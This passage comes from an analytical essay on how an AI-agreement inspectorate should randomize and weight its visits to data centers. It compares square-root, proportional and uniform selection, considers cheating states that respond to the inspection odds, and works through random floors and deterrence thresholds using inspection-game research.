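The inspectorate believes the flagged group's share is 50 percent, but that could be badly wrong. Suppose the true share is 10 percent, or only 2 percent, and the inspectorate keeps the same selection probabilities.

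| Selection rule | True share 50% | True share 10% | True share 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Square-root weights | 16.7% | 10% | 8.7% |
| Proportional weights | 27.8% | 10% | 6.4% |
| Flagged sites only | 50% | 10% | 2% |

At a true share of 10 percent, all four rules perform equally well. The flagged sites are a tenth of all sites, so if they have a tenth of the risk, the flags carry no information and it doesn't matter which sites inspectors visit. Targeting the flagged sites then doesn't lower expected detection, but it does create false confidence. An inspectorate that visited only flagged sites would think it had a 50 percent chance of catching the violation when the true chance was 10 percent.

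Below 10 percent, a violating site is less likely to be flagged than an innocent one, and every kind of targeting does worse than a lottery. Ordinary errors in a power estimate are unlikely to cause this, since they would only make the flags closer to random. It could happen if a state planted tips about its innocent sites, or if the inspectorate relied on military links to flag sites and the cheater had deliberately chosen a civilian data center.

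Errors in the size of the weights matter less than errors in their order. The ten best sites to visit are the same whether a flagged site is three times or 26 times as likely as another to be in violation. But under proportional or square-root weights, changing that ratio changes every site's selection probability.

Mistaken flags also do less damage if inspectors keep going until they find the violation. *Search Games with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou, 2024) studies searches guided by a hint that may be false. By its formulas, inspectors who start with the flagged sites among the 100 need an average of 5.5 visits to find the violation if it is at a flagged site, and 55.5 if it is elsewhere. A search in random order takes 50.5 visits on average wherever the violation is. Following the flags therefore saves an average of 45 visits when they are right and adds five when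 they are wrong, because there are only ten flagged sites to get through. The paper proves that no search can lower either the 5.5 or the 55.5 without raising the other.

But at ten inspections a year, 55 visits take more than five years. A violation at an unflagged site would be safe from inspection for the whole first year, and a training run could easily finish by then.

### Press's case for square roots

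The main argument for square-root weights, which target less strongly than proportional ones, comes from Press (2009), *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. The paper is about screening people at places such as airports. In its model, one person in a large population is a wrongdoer, and officials know how likely each person is to be the one. They draw people for screening one at a time, and each draw is independent of the last, so they may well screen the same innocent traveler repeatedly. The problem is to set the selection probabilities so that officials find the wrongdoer in the fewest draws on average.

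Let $r_i$ be the chance of choosing site $i$ on a single draw, so that the $r_i$ add up to 1. If the violation is at a site with a 1 in 20 chance per draw, inspectors will need 20 draws on average to reach it, and in general they will need $1/r_i$. Averaging over the places where the violation may be gives

$$\text{average number of draws}=\sum_i \frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

Under uniform selection every $r_i$ is 1/100, so the average is 100 draws. Under proportional selection $r_i$ equals $p_i$, so each term in the sum is 1 and the total is again 100. For any number of sites and any set of weights, proportional and uniform selection need the same number of draws on average.

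The averages for the two groups of sites help explain this odd result. Under proportional weights, inspectors need 20 draws on average to find a violation at a flagged site, compared with 100 under uniform selection. They need 180 to find a violation at any other site, because half of their draws go to the ten flagged sites, even after those sites have been checked. The two cases are equally likely here, so the 80 draws saved in the first offset the 80 added in the second.

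To find the best probabilities, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one site to another. Raising $r_i$ slightly shortens the average search at a rate of $p_i/r_i^2$. If this rate is higher at one site than at another, the inspectorate can shorten the search by moving probability toward the first site, so at the optimum the rate must be the same everywhere. That means $r_i^2$ is proportional to $p_i$, or

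$$r_i=\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}}$$

This is the *square-root rule*. Under proportional weights, the rate is 20 at a flagged site and 180 at an unflagged one, so flagged sites get too many draws. Under square-root weights, it is 80 at both. Inspectors then need an average of 40 draws if the violation is at a flagged site and 120 if it is not, for an overall average of 80 draws. *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) uses a standard inequality to prove that no other fixed probabilities give a lower average.

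An inspectorate that keeps records can do better than all of these. If it visits the flagged sites first, then the others, and never returns to a site it has cleared, it needs an average of 5.5 visits in one case and 55.5 in the other, or 30.5 overall. Press calls this the authoritarian strategy because a government would have to list its whole population and screen people in order of suspicion. That is a serious objection to using it on people, but not on data centers, because an inspectorate would already have a list of declared sites and could record which ones it had visited.

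Scientific American's *Face Value* reported Press's result as showing that strong profiling is no more effective than random checks. This is true of the average number of draws, but proportional weights still nearly triple expected detection in a single round. The two measures can differ because a few very long searches greatly raise the average. The next table shows the chance of catching the violation within several rounds of ten inspections. In the first four rows, the inspectorate uses the same selection probabilities in every round, whatever it finds.

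| Selection rule | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| Square-root weights | 17% | 56% | 76% | 91% |
| Proportional weights | 28% | 61% | 72% | 84% |
| Flagged sites only | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Highest weights first, with records | 50% | 72% | 100% | 100% |

Proportional weights give much higher expected detection than uniform selection at first but lower expected detection by the twentieth round, when nearly all the remaining risk is at unflagged sites that inspectors seldom visit. Meng derives the best selection probabilities for a given number of forgetful rounds, and these get closer to uniform as the number of rounds increases. In this example, the best probability of selecting a flagged site is 100 percent for one round, 46 percent for five and 19 percent for twenty.

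Meng also objects to Press's goal. A terrorist who boards a plane with a bomb won't come back to be screened again, so screening should maximize the chance of catching the terrorist the first time. The same objection applies to inspecting a data center if the forbidden training run will finish before the next round of inspections.

A follow-up article by Press made a smaller mistake. Its version of the formula can give probabilities above 100 percent when there are many inspections. With 50 inspections in the example, each flagged site would have a 125 percent probability of being inspected. Meng corrects this by always inspecting such sites and dividing the remaining inspections among the other sites by the square-root rule.

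The possibility of missing a violation affects the highest-weights rule and the square-root rule in opposite ways. Suppose a visit finds a violation 25 percent of the time at a flagged site and always at the others. In a single round, this makes flagged sites less attractive because each visit there is less likely to find a violation. But under repeated draws, Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that the best probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{p_i/d_i}$, so a flagged site should get six times as many draws as another site instead of three. This is because the inspectorate intends to search until it finds the violation, which takes more attempts at a site where violations are easy to miss.

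### Violations that start after a visit

Records are less useful if new violations can begin at any time. A site that was clean in March may have a hidden room full of chips by June, so inspectors can't rule it out permanently. Because some of their records go out of date, the square-root rule becomes relevant again.

*Optimizing Static and Adaptive Probing Schedules for Rapid Event Detection* (Mahmoody, Kornaropoulos and Upfal, 2015) studies this problem for computer systems, where a monitor can check only a few machines or websites at a time and new events keep appearing at all of them. The aim is to minimize the average delay before the monitor detects an event. In the example, suppose that new violations are nine times as likely to start at a flagged site as at an unflagged one, each violation lasts until inspectors find it, and the ten inspections are spread evenly over a year.

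| How often inspectors visit | Flagged site | Other site | Average delay, random draws | Average delay, regular intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every 10 years | Every 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Square-root weights | Every 4 years | Every 12 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Proportional weights | Every 2 years | Every 18 years | 10 years | 5 years |

Inspecting at regular intervals halves the delay, because inspectors never return to a site they have just seen. The square-root rule gives the shortest delay whether visits are random or regular. Mahmoody and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average delay for every possible schedule, including ones that use records. In this example the limit is 4 years, and random draws by the square-root rule average 8.

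Similar results hold for other systems. *Probe Scheduling for Efficient Detection of Silent Failures* (Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues, 2013) studies how to find unreported faults in computer networks. It attributes the basic square-root law to the networking researcher Leonard Kleinrock, and shows that the best forgetful schedule takes at most twice as long on average to find a fault as the best schedule of any kind. *Fresh-CSMA* (2022) describes the same rule, with the same factor of two, for keeping information from many wireless sources up to date.

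The longer delay may be worth accepting, because if visits come at regular intervals, an operator who has just had one knows that the next is years away. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) gives a timetable for inspecting ten units 25 times each in a year, with irregular gaps between visits so that operators can't use past inspections to predict the next one.

Always inspecting the site that currently looks most suspicious does worse here than the square-root rule. Suspicion of a site grows with the time since its last visit, and it grows nine times as fast at a flagged site. Inspectors would therefore visit flagged sites nine times as often, which is the proportional schedule, with an average delay of 5 years instead of 4. The loss can be much larger. Mahmoody and colleagues give a case in which each site is half as likely as the one before it to produce an event. As the number of sites increases,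 the delay keeps growing if inspectors always choose the most suspicious site, but stays below a fixed limit under the square-root rule.

All of these delays are long compared with a training run of several months. If a run lasts six months and leaves no trace, inspectors have to arrive while it is under way, and with an average delay of 4 years they usually won't. For such short violations, each extra visit to a site adds about the same chance of catching one, so the inspectorate should concentrate on the sites most likely to have violations, as it would in a single round. The square-root rule suits violations that last for years, such as a hidden stock of chips, or that leave lasting evidence, such as activity logs.

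The choice of rule also depends on whether a signal points to a current violation or a lasting risk. Unexplained power use or a credible tip suggests that a violation is happening now, so inspectors should visit that site first, and soon. A military link is a lasting risk, so it is a reason to keep visiting the site more often than others. If the inspectorate thinks such sites are nine times as risky as others, visiting them three times as often is about right.

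## What targeting loses when a cheater can predict it

The expected-detection figures assume that the selection probabilities did not influence where the violation is. A *responsive cheater* looks at the probabilities before choosing a site. Against such a cheater, the inspectorate can rely only on its *worst-case detection*, the chance of catching a violation at the site where detection is least likely. The next table adds this figure to the earlier example of 100 sites, ten of them flagged, with ten inspections per round.

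| Selection rule | Expected detection | Worst-case detection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% |
| Square-root weights | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Proportional weights | 27.8% | 5.6% |
| Flagged sites only | 50% | 0% |

The rules rank in opposite order in the two columns. Under every rule except the uniform one, a responsive cheater picks one of the 90 unflagged sites, so worst-case detection is an unflagged site's chance of being selected.

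Ten inspections across 100 sites give an average selection probability of 10 percent. The lowest probability can't be above the average, so no rule can guarantee more than a 10 percent chance of selecting the cheater's site, and only a rule that gives every site exactly 10 percent can guarantee that much. If sites are equally valuable to a cheater who responds to the selection rule, the inspectorate's best strategy is therefore to make detection equally likely at every site.

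The cheater can also protect itself by picking a site at random. It then faces a 10 percent chance of detection whatever the inspectorate does. If both sides randomize evenly, neither can do better by changing its own strategy, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. Lidbetter describes a similar result for searches that continue until the searcher finds the object. The hider's best strategy gives every box some chance of holding the object. If the hider never used a certain box, the searcher would have no reason to open it, and that box would become the perfect hiding place.

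When some sites are harder to search than others, the inspectorate should equalize the chance of detection rather than the chance of a visit. Suppose a visit finds a violation only half the time at ten large sites and always at the other 90. The large sites should then have an 18.2 percent chance of a visit and the others 9.1 percent, which makes the chance of detection 9.1 percent everywhere. The advice is the opposite for a single round against a cheater who does not adapt, because a low chance of success then makes a site less attractive to visit. Better searches would also help. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data center's design and inspecting it during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

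Not every cheater can move to a site that is less likely to be inspected. A company with one data center has no other site, and an operator who has already filled a back room with chips may find it expensive to move them. A government with dozens of sites has much more choice, and it is also the kind of violator that parties to an international agreement would worry about most.

### Weighting sites by what could be hidden there

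Giving every site the same chance of detection is best only if the cheater would gain equally at each one. But a training run that would take more than a year on 5,000 chips could finish in about three weeks at a data center with 100,000 of the same chips.

Suppose that ten of the 100 sites are worth three times as much to a cheater as the other 90, and that a cheater who is caught gains nothing. With a selection probability of $q$, the cheater's average gain is $3(1-q)$ at a valuable site and $1-q$ at an ordinary one. Under uniform selection these come to 2.7 and 0.9, so the cheater chooses a valuable site. The inspectorate can lower the 2.7 by moving visits to the valuable sites, and it should continue until the two gains are equal:

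$$3(1-q_H)=1-q_L,\qquad 10\,q_H+90\,q_L=10$$

Here $q_H$ is the probability that a given valuable site is selected, and $q_L$ is the same probability for an ordinary site. Solving gives a $q_H$ of about 68 percent and a $q_L$ of about 3.6 percent, which lowers the cheater's average gain to 0.96 whichever site it chooses.

Worst-case detection is now only 3.6 percent, lower than under proportional risk weights, but that figure applies to violations worth a third as much. When sites differ in value, worst-case detection alone is a poor guide, and the inspectorate should aim to minimize the largest average gain a cheater can get.

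These probabilities are as uneven as under a heavily targeted rule, but they depend on what could be hidden at a site, not on whether anyone suspects the site. A cheater who knows them in advance still has no better site to choose.

Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, solve the general problem of one inspector, many sites and a violator who can fully violate at only one of them. If the inspector can inspect any site as heavily as it likes, the solution for every site worth inspecting is

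$$q_i=\frac{a_i-\delta}{b_i}$$

where $a_i$ is what the cheater gains at site $i$ without an inspection, and $b_i$ is what an inspection takes away, including any penalty. The number $\delta$ is the cheater's average gain, which is the same at all these sites. The inspectorate sets it so that the selection probabilities add up to the number of inspections.

A site where the cheater could never gain more than $\delta$ gets no inspections. With six inspections instead of ten, for example, the ten valuable sites would each have a 60 percent chance of a visit and the other 90 would have none. A cheater would still gain more at a valuable site, 1.2 on average, than the certain 1 at an ordinary site. Neglecting the 90 sites is therefore correct in the model, but it relies on knowing what each site is worth. If the inspectorate has underestimated one of those sites, a cheater can use it without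 risk, which is one reason to want a random floor.

The 68 and 3.6 percent figures also depend on the assumption that a caught cheater loses only the gain. If it also incurs a penalty of 3 at any site, the best probabilities become 38 percent and 6.9 percent. The penalty is large compared with the gain at an ordinary site, so a small chance of a visit deters cheating more there, and the inspectorate can use its visits better by spreading them more evenly.

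An AI agency that weighted sites by stakes would mostly inspect the largest ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and recommends that any data center inspections focus only on the largest clusters. Ignoring small clusters would be right if they were useless for forbidden work, but developers can increasingly split a training run across several locations. A more cautious rule would give small sites a low weight instead of zero.

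Inspectors may find it difficult to know what a cheater values. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) simulates a state that diverts material from a uranium enrichment plant. It weights the chance of detection by the quantity and quality of the material obtained. Varying how much the state cares about each changes the best strategies for both the state and the inspectors. An AI inspectorate would also find it difficult to tell a state in a hurry, which would need a very large site, from a patient one, which might accept a medium-sized site.

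A military link can also affect a site's weight, apart from any suspicion it raises, if guards make the building harder for inspectors to search. Each visit is then less likely to detect cheating, so the site needs more visits to bring detection up to the level elsewhere. But if inspectors can search a military data center as easily as a civilian one, and it has the same equipment, a responsive cheater has no reason to prefer it, so the inspectorate has no reason to visit it more often.

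### Several things to hide

The calculations so far concern one violation at one site. A state might instead hide thousands of diverted chips in small batches. Port inspections are a closer comparison for that case, because smugglers usually spread their goods over many containers.

In *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, McCann and Dahan study an inspector with several teams and a smuggler with several items. In their example, five locations have room for 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 items, and the smuggler has 16 items, enough to fill them all. The inspector has four teams, which detect 90, 80, 80 and 55 percent of the items where they search. The three best teams rotate at random among the three largest locations, so each item there has an 83 percent chance of being detected. The fourth team always goes to the fourth location, and nobody inspects the smallest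 one.

So the inspector makes detection equally likely at locations of roughly similar importance and sends its best teams where the smuggler can hide the most. It can ignore the smallest location because the smuggler has far more to hide than would fit there. If the smuggler had only one item, the same method would group all five locations together and make detection equally likely at each. A secret training run at one site is more like the single item, so the example gives little reason to ignore small data centers.

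McCann and Dahan also estimate the value of intelligence. They model a drug agency that spends \$1 million a year on teams to inspect ports in California or Florida and does not know which of six mixtures of drugs a cartel will ship. Going from complete uncertainty to certainty about the mixture raises the expected value of the drugs seized by \$20.04 million a year in California and \$7.38 million in Florida. In California, the first small reduction in uncertainty adds almost nothing compared with later ones.

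This intelligence is about what the cartel ships, and the cartel still chooses the ports strategically, so information can be valuable even when the other side responds to inspections. For an AI inspectorate, the equivalent would be learning whether a state wanted to train one large model or to move chips out of the registry. That would help it judge which sites were worth the most to the state, even if no informant could name a site.

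### Alarms that follow the violation

It would be wrong to conclude that a responsive cheater can escape all targeting, since some signals move with the violation.

Consider again the test for unusual power use that raises an alarm at 60 percent of violating sites and 5 percent of compliant ones, and suppose that it works equally well at all 100 sites. The inspectorate visits every site with an alarm and chooses the rest of its ten visits by lot. (If there are more than ten alarms, which is rare, it draws lots among those sites.)

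On average, about five of the 99 compliant sites raise false alarms. That leaves about five visits for the roughly 95 sites without an alarm, so each of these has a 5.3 percent chance of a visit. The violating site has a 60 percent chance of raising an alarm and getting a visit, and a 40 percent chance of taking part in the lottery:

$$0.6+0.4\times 0.053\approx 0.62$$

Worst-case detection is therefore about 62 percent, compared with 10 percent for a pure lottery, and the cheater can't lower it by moving to another site. If the inspectorate instead used all ten visits on sites with military tenants, a responsive cheater would use a civilian site and worst-case detection would be zero.

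The result depends on the quality of the test. With a true-alarm rate of 26 percent, the figure calculated earlier for a site with 1.3 times its declared power capacity, worst-case detection would be about 30 percent. A forbidden run on declared chips might not raise this alarm, and the rule would then catch only 5.3 percent of violations, about half as many as a pure lottery, because false alarms would use up half of the visits.

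False alarms do little harm until there are more of them than the inspectorate can check. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 10 percent, detection would fall from 62 to about 53 percent. At 20 percent there would be about 20 false alarms for ten visits, and detection would fall to 30 percent. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022) similarly finds that the value of an alert to the defender depends almost entirely on how well it detects the attacker, and that the total number of alerts hardly matters unless it far exceeds the number of true ones. A state that could cause false alarms at its innocent sites might create more than an AI inspectorate could check.

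A test may also work better at some sites than at others, so the cheater can again choose a site where detection is less likely. If the true-alarm rate were only 20 percent at 20 of the sites, a cheater would prefer those, and detection there would be 24 percent. Random visits are most useful where the true-alarm rate is lowest, so the inspectorate could hold its lottery only among those 20 sites. Detection would then rise to about 41 percent there and fall from 62 to 60 percent at the others.

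*Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015) studies guards who know that an attack has begun but not exactly where. An AI inspectorate would be in this position if a tip named a company with 25 data centers but not the site of the violation. Using all ten visits on randomly chosen sites at that company would give the inspectorate a 40 percent chance of finding the violation if the tip was right, four times the chance under uniform selection. It would then have no visits left for other companies that round, so it would probably want to hold some back unless the source was very reliable.

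### How quickly a state could learn the odds

An inspectorate that targets sites can limit the loss of worst-case detection by keeping its risk weights secret, but only for a few rounds, because the host state sees every visit. Suppose one state owns all 100 sites, the inspectorate uses proportional weights, and the state knows nothing about them at first. If the state cheats at a site chosen at random, it has a 10 percent chance of being detected. If it watches one round of inspections and then picks at random among the sites that inspectors have not visited, the chance falls to 8.0 percent. The chance is 6.9 percent after two rounds and 5.8 percent after five, close to the 5.6 percent it would face if it knew the weights.

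Learning a particular site's weight takes much longer. A state would need roughly 270 rounds to tell from visits to one site whether its selection probability was 5.6 or 8.3 percent. But it doesn't need to know this, because it only has to find a neglected site, and most sites are neglected.

A cheater with a good guess about which sites are flagged would learn even faster. If the ten flagged sites are the ones with military tenants, inspectors will visit about five of them in the first round and five of the other 90. Under uniform selection, the chance that five or more of the ten visits would go to military sites is less than one in 1,000, so one round would be enough to confirm the guess.

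Security-game research, which studies how to guard targets such as airports against an attacker who can watch the guards, treats this problem more generally. In *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) ask how much a defender loses by planning for an attacker who knows all the probabilities when the real attacker has seen only a limited number of draws from them. For games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, they prove that the defender loses little if the attacker has seen many draws, because the upper limit on the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws.

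This guarantee is weak for an inspectorate with one round a year. With ten inspections per round and ten rounds, the constants in the proof allow a loss of 1.4 on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. The limit falls to 0.2 after about 1,000 rounds, which an airport patrol might reach in a few years but an AI inspectorate never would. Blum and colleagues also construct games in which a defender who plans for a fully informed attacker loses a great deal, because the defender has many more guards than the attacker has observations. The attacker in their model assumes that the draws it has seen are the whole pattern, so it thinks a target it has never seen guarded is completely safe to attack, though a real government would probably be more careful.

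Other researchers have tried to model what an attacker would believe. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues) gives the attacker initial beliefs, which the attacker updates after each observation. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues) adds a cost for surveillance and lets the attacker decide when to stop watching. A state that hosts inspections sees them without any extra effort, but waiting another year to cheat could put it behind if its rivals are making progress.

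An inspectorate may not need to know how much the state has learned about its selection probabilities. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a condition that holds when each inspection covers a single site, the best strategy against an attacker who can observe the probabilities is also an equilibrium strategy against one who can't. In the 100-site example with equally valuable sites, uniform selection is therefore the safe choice whether or not the state can observe the probabilities. Secrecy would matter more if the inspectorate could mislead the state about the weights, but it would have little left to conceal after a few rounds of proportional targeting.

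Hiding what the inspectors' equipment can do may not help much either. McCann and Dahan find that the smuggler's equilibrium strategy does not depend on how good the inspector's teams are, so the inspector gains nothing by concealing their quality. In the model, the smuggler cares only that better teams go to more important locations. The result might not hold if a cheater could adapt its hiding method to a particular sensor.

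If inspectors choose 10 of 100 sites uniformly at random, a cheater gains nothing from knowing that each site has a 10 percent chance of a visit, but it gains a lot from learning whether one particular site is on this year's list. The site is off the list 90 percent of the time, and the cheater can then use it safely. Otherwise it goes elsewhere and faces nine visits among the other 99 sites. Its overall chance of detection falls from 10 percent to 0.9 percent. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies leaks of this kind, which can come from an insider or from surveillance just before an attack, and designs strategies for a defender who expects some leakage. An AI inspectorate could reduce the danger by drawing each site shortly before the visit, so that for most of the year there is no list to leak.

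### Announcing the odds

If good odds stay good when the cheater knows them, the inspectorate can publish them, and there is a case that it should. The *deterrence threshold* is the detection probability above which cheating no longer pays. In the simplest inspection game described by Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, a violator gains 2 if nobody inspects and loses 1 if an inspector comes, while complying brings 0. Cheating stops paying when the chance of inspection is above two thirds. In general, for a gain $l$, a fine $f$ and a chance $\lambda$ that an inspection finds the violation, the required chance of inspection is

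$$q^*=\frac{l}{\lambda(l+f)}$$

If inspections find the violation only half the time, the formula gives 133 percent in this example, so even constant inspection would not deter the violator. Better searches or a larger fine would be needed.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the equilibrium rate of inspection depends entirely on the violator's payoffs, so the inspectorate's own costs don't affect it. Weighting sites by stakes follows the same logic.

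*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to restrain AI development, and calculates that secretly advancing stops being worthwhile for a country once its chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent. In the 100-site example, proportional weights give each flagged site a 50 percent chance of a visit, but they would not deter a country that could cheat at even one site with a 5.6 percent chance. Uniform selection would need 32 inspections a year to reach the threshold at every site. Visiting the sites with alarms first would exceed it with ten inspections, if the test were as good as assumed.

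The 32 percent depends on the model's payoffs and is only enough to deter a rational country. If a country cheated anyway at that threshold, its secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Keeping that figure below 10 percent over the same 12 months would take about six times the rate of detection. AI proposals also largely omit the penalty side of the calculation. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not specify what response to a violation would deter it. Deutsch and colleagues cite a study by Haphuriwat and colleagues, which found that deterrence is likely to require inspecting everything unless there is a threat of severe retaliation.

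Publishing the odds of inspection helps because an inspectorate that hasn't committed to them has trouble convincing a state that it will keep inspecting. If the state always complied, inspections would seem a waste of money and the inspectorate would be tempted to stop. The state would then start cheating. In equilibrium, both sides randomize, so the state cheats some of the time.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), which builds on Michael Maschler's 1966 work, shows how an announcement changes this. The inspector commits to the same probabilities as before and lets a "roulette wheel" with verifiable odds decide when to inspect. The state then has nothing to gain by cheating, and it complies as long as the inspector has inspections left. If it were still undecided, a slightly higher probability of inspection would be enough to make it comply. The state's average payoff stays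 the same, but the inspector does better because it no longer faces violations.

The argument assumes that the inspector would rather see compliance than catch a violator, which is surely true of an AI agreement. It also requires the inspectorate to keep inspecting after years of clean results, when governments may want to cut its budget. In their survey *Inspection games* (2002), Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir consider it natural for an inspector to lead in this way. Avenhaus and Okada conclude in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, announced procedures can still bring about legal behavior when inspections sometimes raise false alarms. In domestic security, *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) similarly describes strategies in which the defender's policy has to be both random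 and announced, because its purpose is to steer the attacker toward a particular choice.

### When the state can count the visits

Announcing the number of inspections per year is a weakness because the state can tell when the inspectors have used them up. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (RAND Corporation, 1962) was an early analysis of how to spread a fixed number of inspections over time. Its examples were weapons coming off an assembly line and earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

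Suppose a site can have one inspection in a year of three equal periods, and a cheater who is caught loses as much as it would gain by succeeding. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should visit in each of the first two periods with probability 25 percent and in the last with probability 50 percent. The last period needs more because a cheater who waits until then knows whether the inspection is still to come. Even with these probabilities, the cheater gains on average half of what it would without inspections, whichever period it plans to cheat in.

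Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an average frequency of inspections and a public random device, rather than a fixed number of inspections. For 100 AI sites, this could mean that each has a 10 percent chance of a visit over the year, spread evenly across the months and unaffected by earlier visits. The inspectorate would usually make between seven and 13 visits and would need enough staff for a busy year. But neither an earlier visit to a site nor a tenth visit overall would make that site safe from inspection for the rest of the year.

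### Many short visits or a few thorough ones

The inspectorate must also decide how much effort to put into each visit. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004), written with the IAEA in mind, analyzes how an inspector should divide limited staff, equipment or time between two parties. The best division depends on whether extra effort at one place brings increasing or diminishing returns.

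Suppose an AI inspectorate has two teams and two operators to inspect. If one team has a 10 percent chance of finding a violation and two teams together have a 50 percent chance, sending one team to each operator gives a 10 percent chance of detection at each. Sending both teams to one operator chosen at random raises that to 25 percent. If instead one team has a 40 percent chance and two have a 60 percent chance, splitting the teams gives 40 percent at each operator, while sending both to one operator chosen at random gives 30 percent.

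Randomly sampling more chips at a site has slightly diminishing returns. In the earlier example, where 20 of 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 50 has a 9.5 percent chance of detecting that, and a sample of 100 has an 18.2 percent chance. Checking 50 chips at each of two such sites therefore gives each site a 9.5 percent chance of detection, while checking 100 at one of them, chosen by lot, gives each a 9.1 percent chance. The difference is so small that travel time would probably determine which option is better. If a team needs two days to reach a site and set up its equipment, a three-day visit leaves one day for inspection and a five-day visit leaves three. This favors fewer, longer visits to randomly chosen sites.

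Searching for a false wall may have increasing returns for another reason, because inspectors who have measured only half a building can't compare its inside with its outside. Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can be very inefficient. For example, an AI agreement that promised every country the same number of inspector-days each year would rule out the concentrated visits such a search requires.

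## Guaranteeing every declared site a minimum chance of inspection

Uniform selection is safe against a responsive cheater but makes no use of intelligence. Visiting only flagged sites makes full use of it but leaves 90 of the 100 sites in the example with no chance of a visit. A random floor lets the inspectorate settle somewhere in between, and the simplest way to provide one is to choose the year's inspections in two draws:

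1. The inspectorate draws some sites by lottery from the whole list, including the flagged sites, with equal chances for all.
2. It sets those sites aside and chooses the rest of its visits by risk weight from the sites that remain.

Suppose inspectors divide their ten visits equally between a lottery of all sites and a random draw from the flagged sites that the lottery missed. The lottery gives every site a 5 percent chance of a visit and picks an average of 0.5 flagged sites. The targeted draw adds five more, so inspectors visit an average of 5.5 of the ten flagged sites. Each flagged site therefore has a 55 percent chance of a visit, and each unflagged site has a 5 percent chance. The violation is equally likely to be in either group, so the overall chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 30 percent.

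If the inspectorate made the targeted draw first and held the lottery among the other 95 sites, expected detection would fall slightly, to 29 percent. But the lottery would include too few flagged sites to represent the whole list, so its results would be harder to use as statistics.

The inspectorate could instead make the second draw in proportion to the weights. About half of the targeted visits would then go to unflagged sites, raising their total chance of a visit to 7.9 percent, and expected detection would be 18 percent. Since the lottery already covers the unflagged sites, it is simpler to send the targeted visits to the sites with the highest weights and break ties by lot.

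The inspectorate can publish this procedure as long as it keeps each result secret until inspectors arrive. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that, for sensors in a network, a defender whose random arrangement leaks before the attack does no better on average than with the best fixed arrangement.

### What a floor costs

Let $f$ be the floor. Guaranteeing it to 100 sites takes $100f$ inspections, which leaves $10-100f$ for the ten flagged sites. Each flagged site then has a selection probability of

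$$f+\frac{10-100f}{10}=1-9f$$

and expected detection is

$$D=0.5(1-9f)+0.5f=0.5-4f$$

The worst-case chance of detection equals the floor, $f$, because a responsive cheater uses an unflagged site. Raising the floor by one percentage point therefore raises worst-case detection by one point and lowers expected detection by four points. The floor can range from zero, where inspectors visit only flagged sites, to 10 percent, where the lottery assigns every inspection.

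The loss is four points because a flagged site is five times as likely as the average site to hold the violation. In general, the loss per point of floor is that ratio minus one. If the flagged group had only 20 percent of the risk, a flagged site would be twice as risky as the average, and each point of floor would lose one point. If the flags carried no information, the floor would cause no loss. An inspectorate that distrusts its own intelligence can therefore accept a higher floor.

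The same equation applies to all the rules compared earlier. Proportional weights, for example, give each unflagged site a 5.6 percent chance of inspection and yield an expected detection of 27.8 percent, just as a 5.6 percent floor would. But proportional weights don't guarantee that chance. If the inspectorate decided that flagged sites were 26 times as risky as others instead of nine times, each unflagged site's chance would fall to 2.9 percent. A floor would keep it from falling below 5.6 percent, even if someone had exaggerated the weights.

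### A known mix of cheaters favors an extreme

It might seem natural to set the floor according to how many cheaters are responsive. Suppose the inspectorate knows that a share $u$ of violations come from unresponsive cheaters, whose locations follow the risk weights, and the rest from responsive ones. The overall chance of detection is

$$u(0.5-4f)+(1-u)f=0.5u+(1-5u)f$$

This is linear in $f$, so the best floor is at one of the two extremes. If more than one in five violations are unresponsive, raising the floor lowers detection, so the best floor is zero. If fewer than one in five are unresponsive, the best floor is 10 percent, which makes selection a pure lottery. At exactly one in five, every floor gives the same 10 percent detection.

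For example, if 30 percent are unresponsive, the chance of detection is 15 percent with no floor, 12.5 percent with a 5 percent floor and 10 percent with a lottery. If 10 percent are unresponsive, it is 5 percent with no floor, 7.5 percent with a 5 percent floor and 10 percent with a lottery.

A cheater that cannot see the selection probabilities may still respond to them, because it can work out what the inspectorate will probably do. The results in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* imply that uniform selection remains a safe choice against such a cheater when sites are equally valuable, even if the inspectorate doesn't know what the cheater can see. An unresponsive cheater, by contrast, doesn't think about inspectors at all. It might be a company that misuses chips it already has without moving them.

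So a preference for compromise is not enough to justify a mixed design. There has to be something that the straight line leaves out.

### Floors that deter

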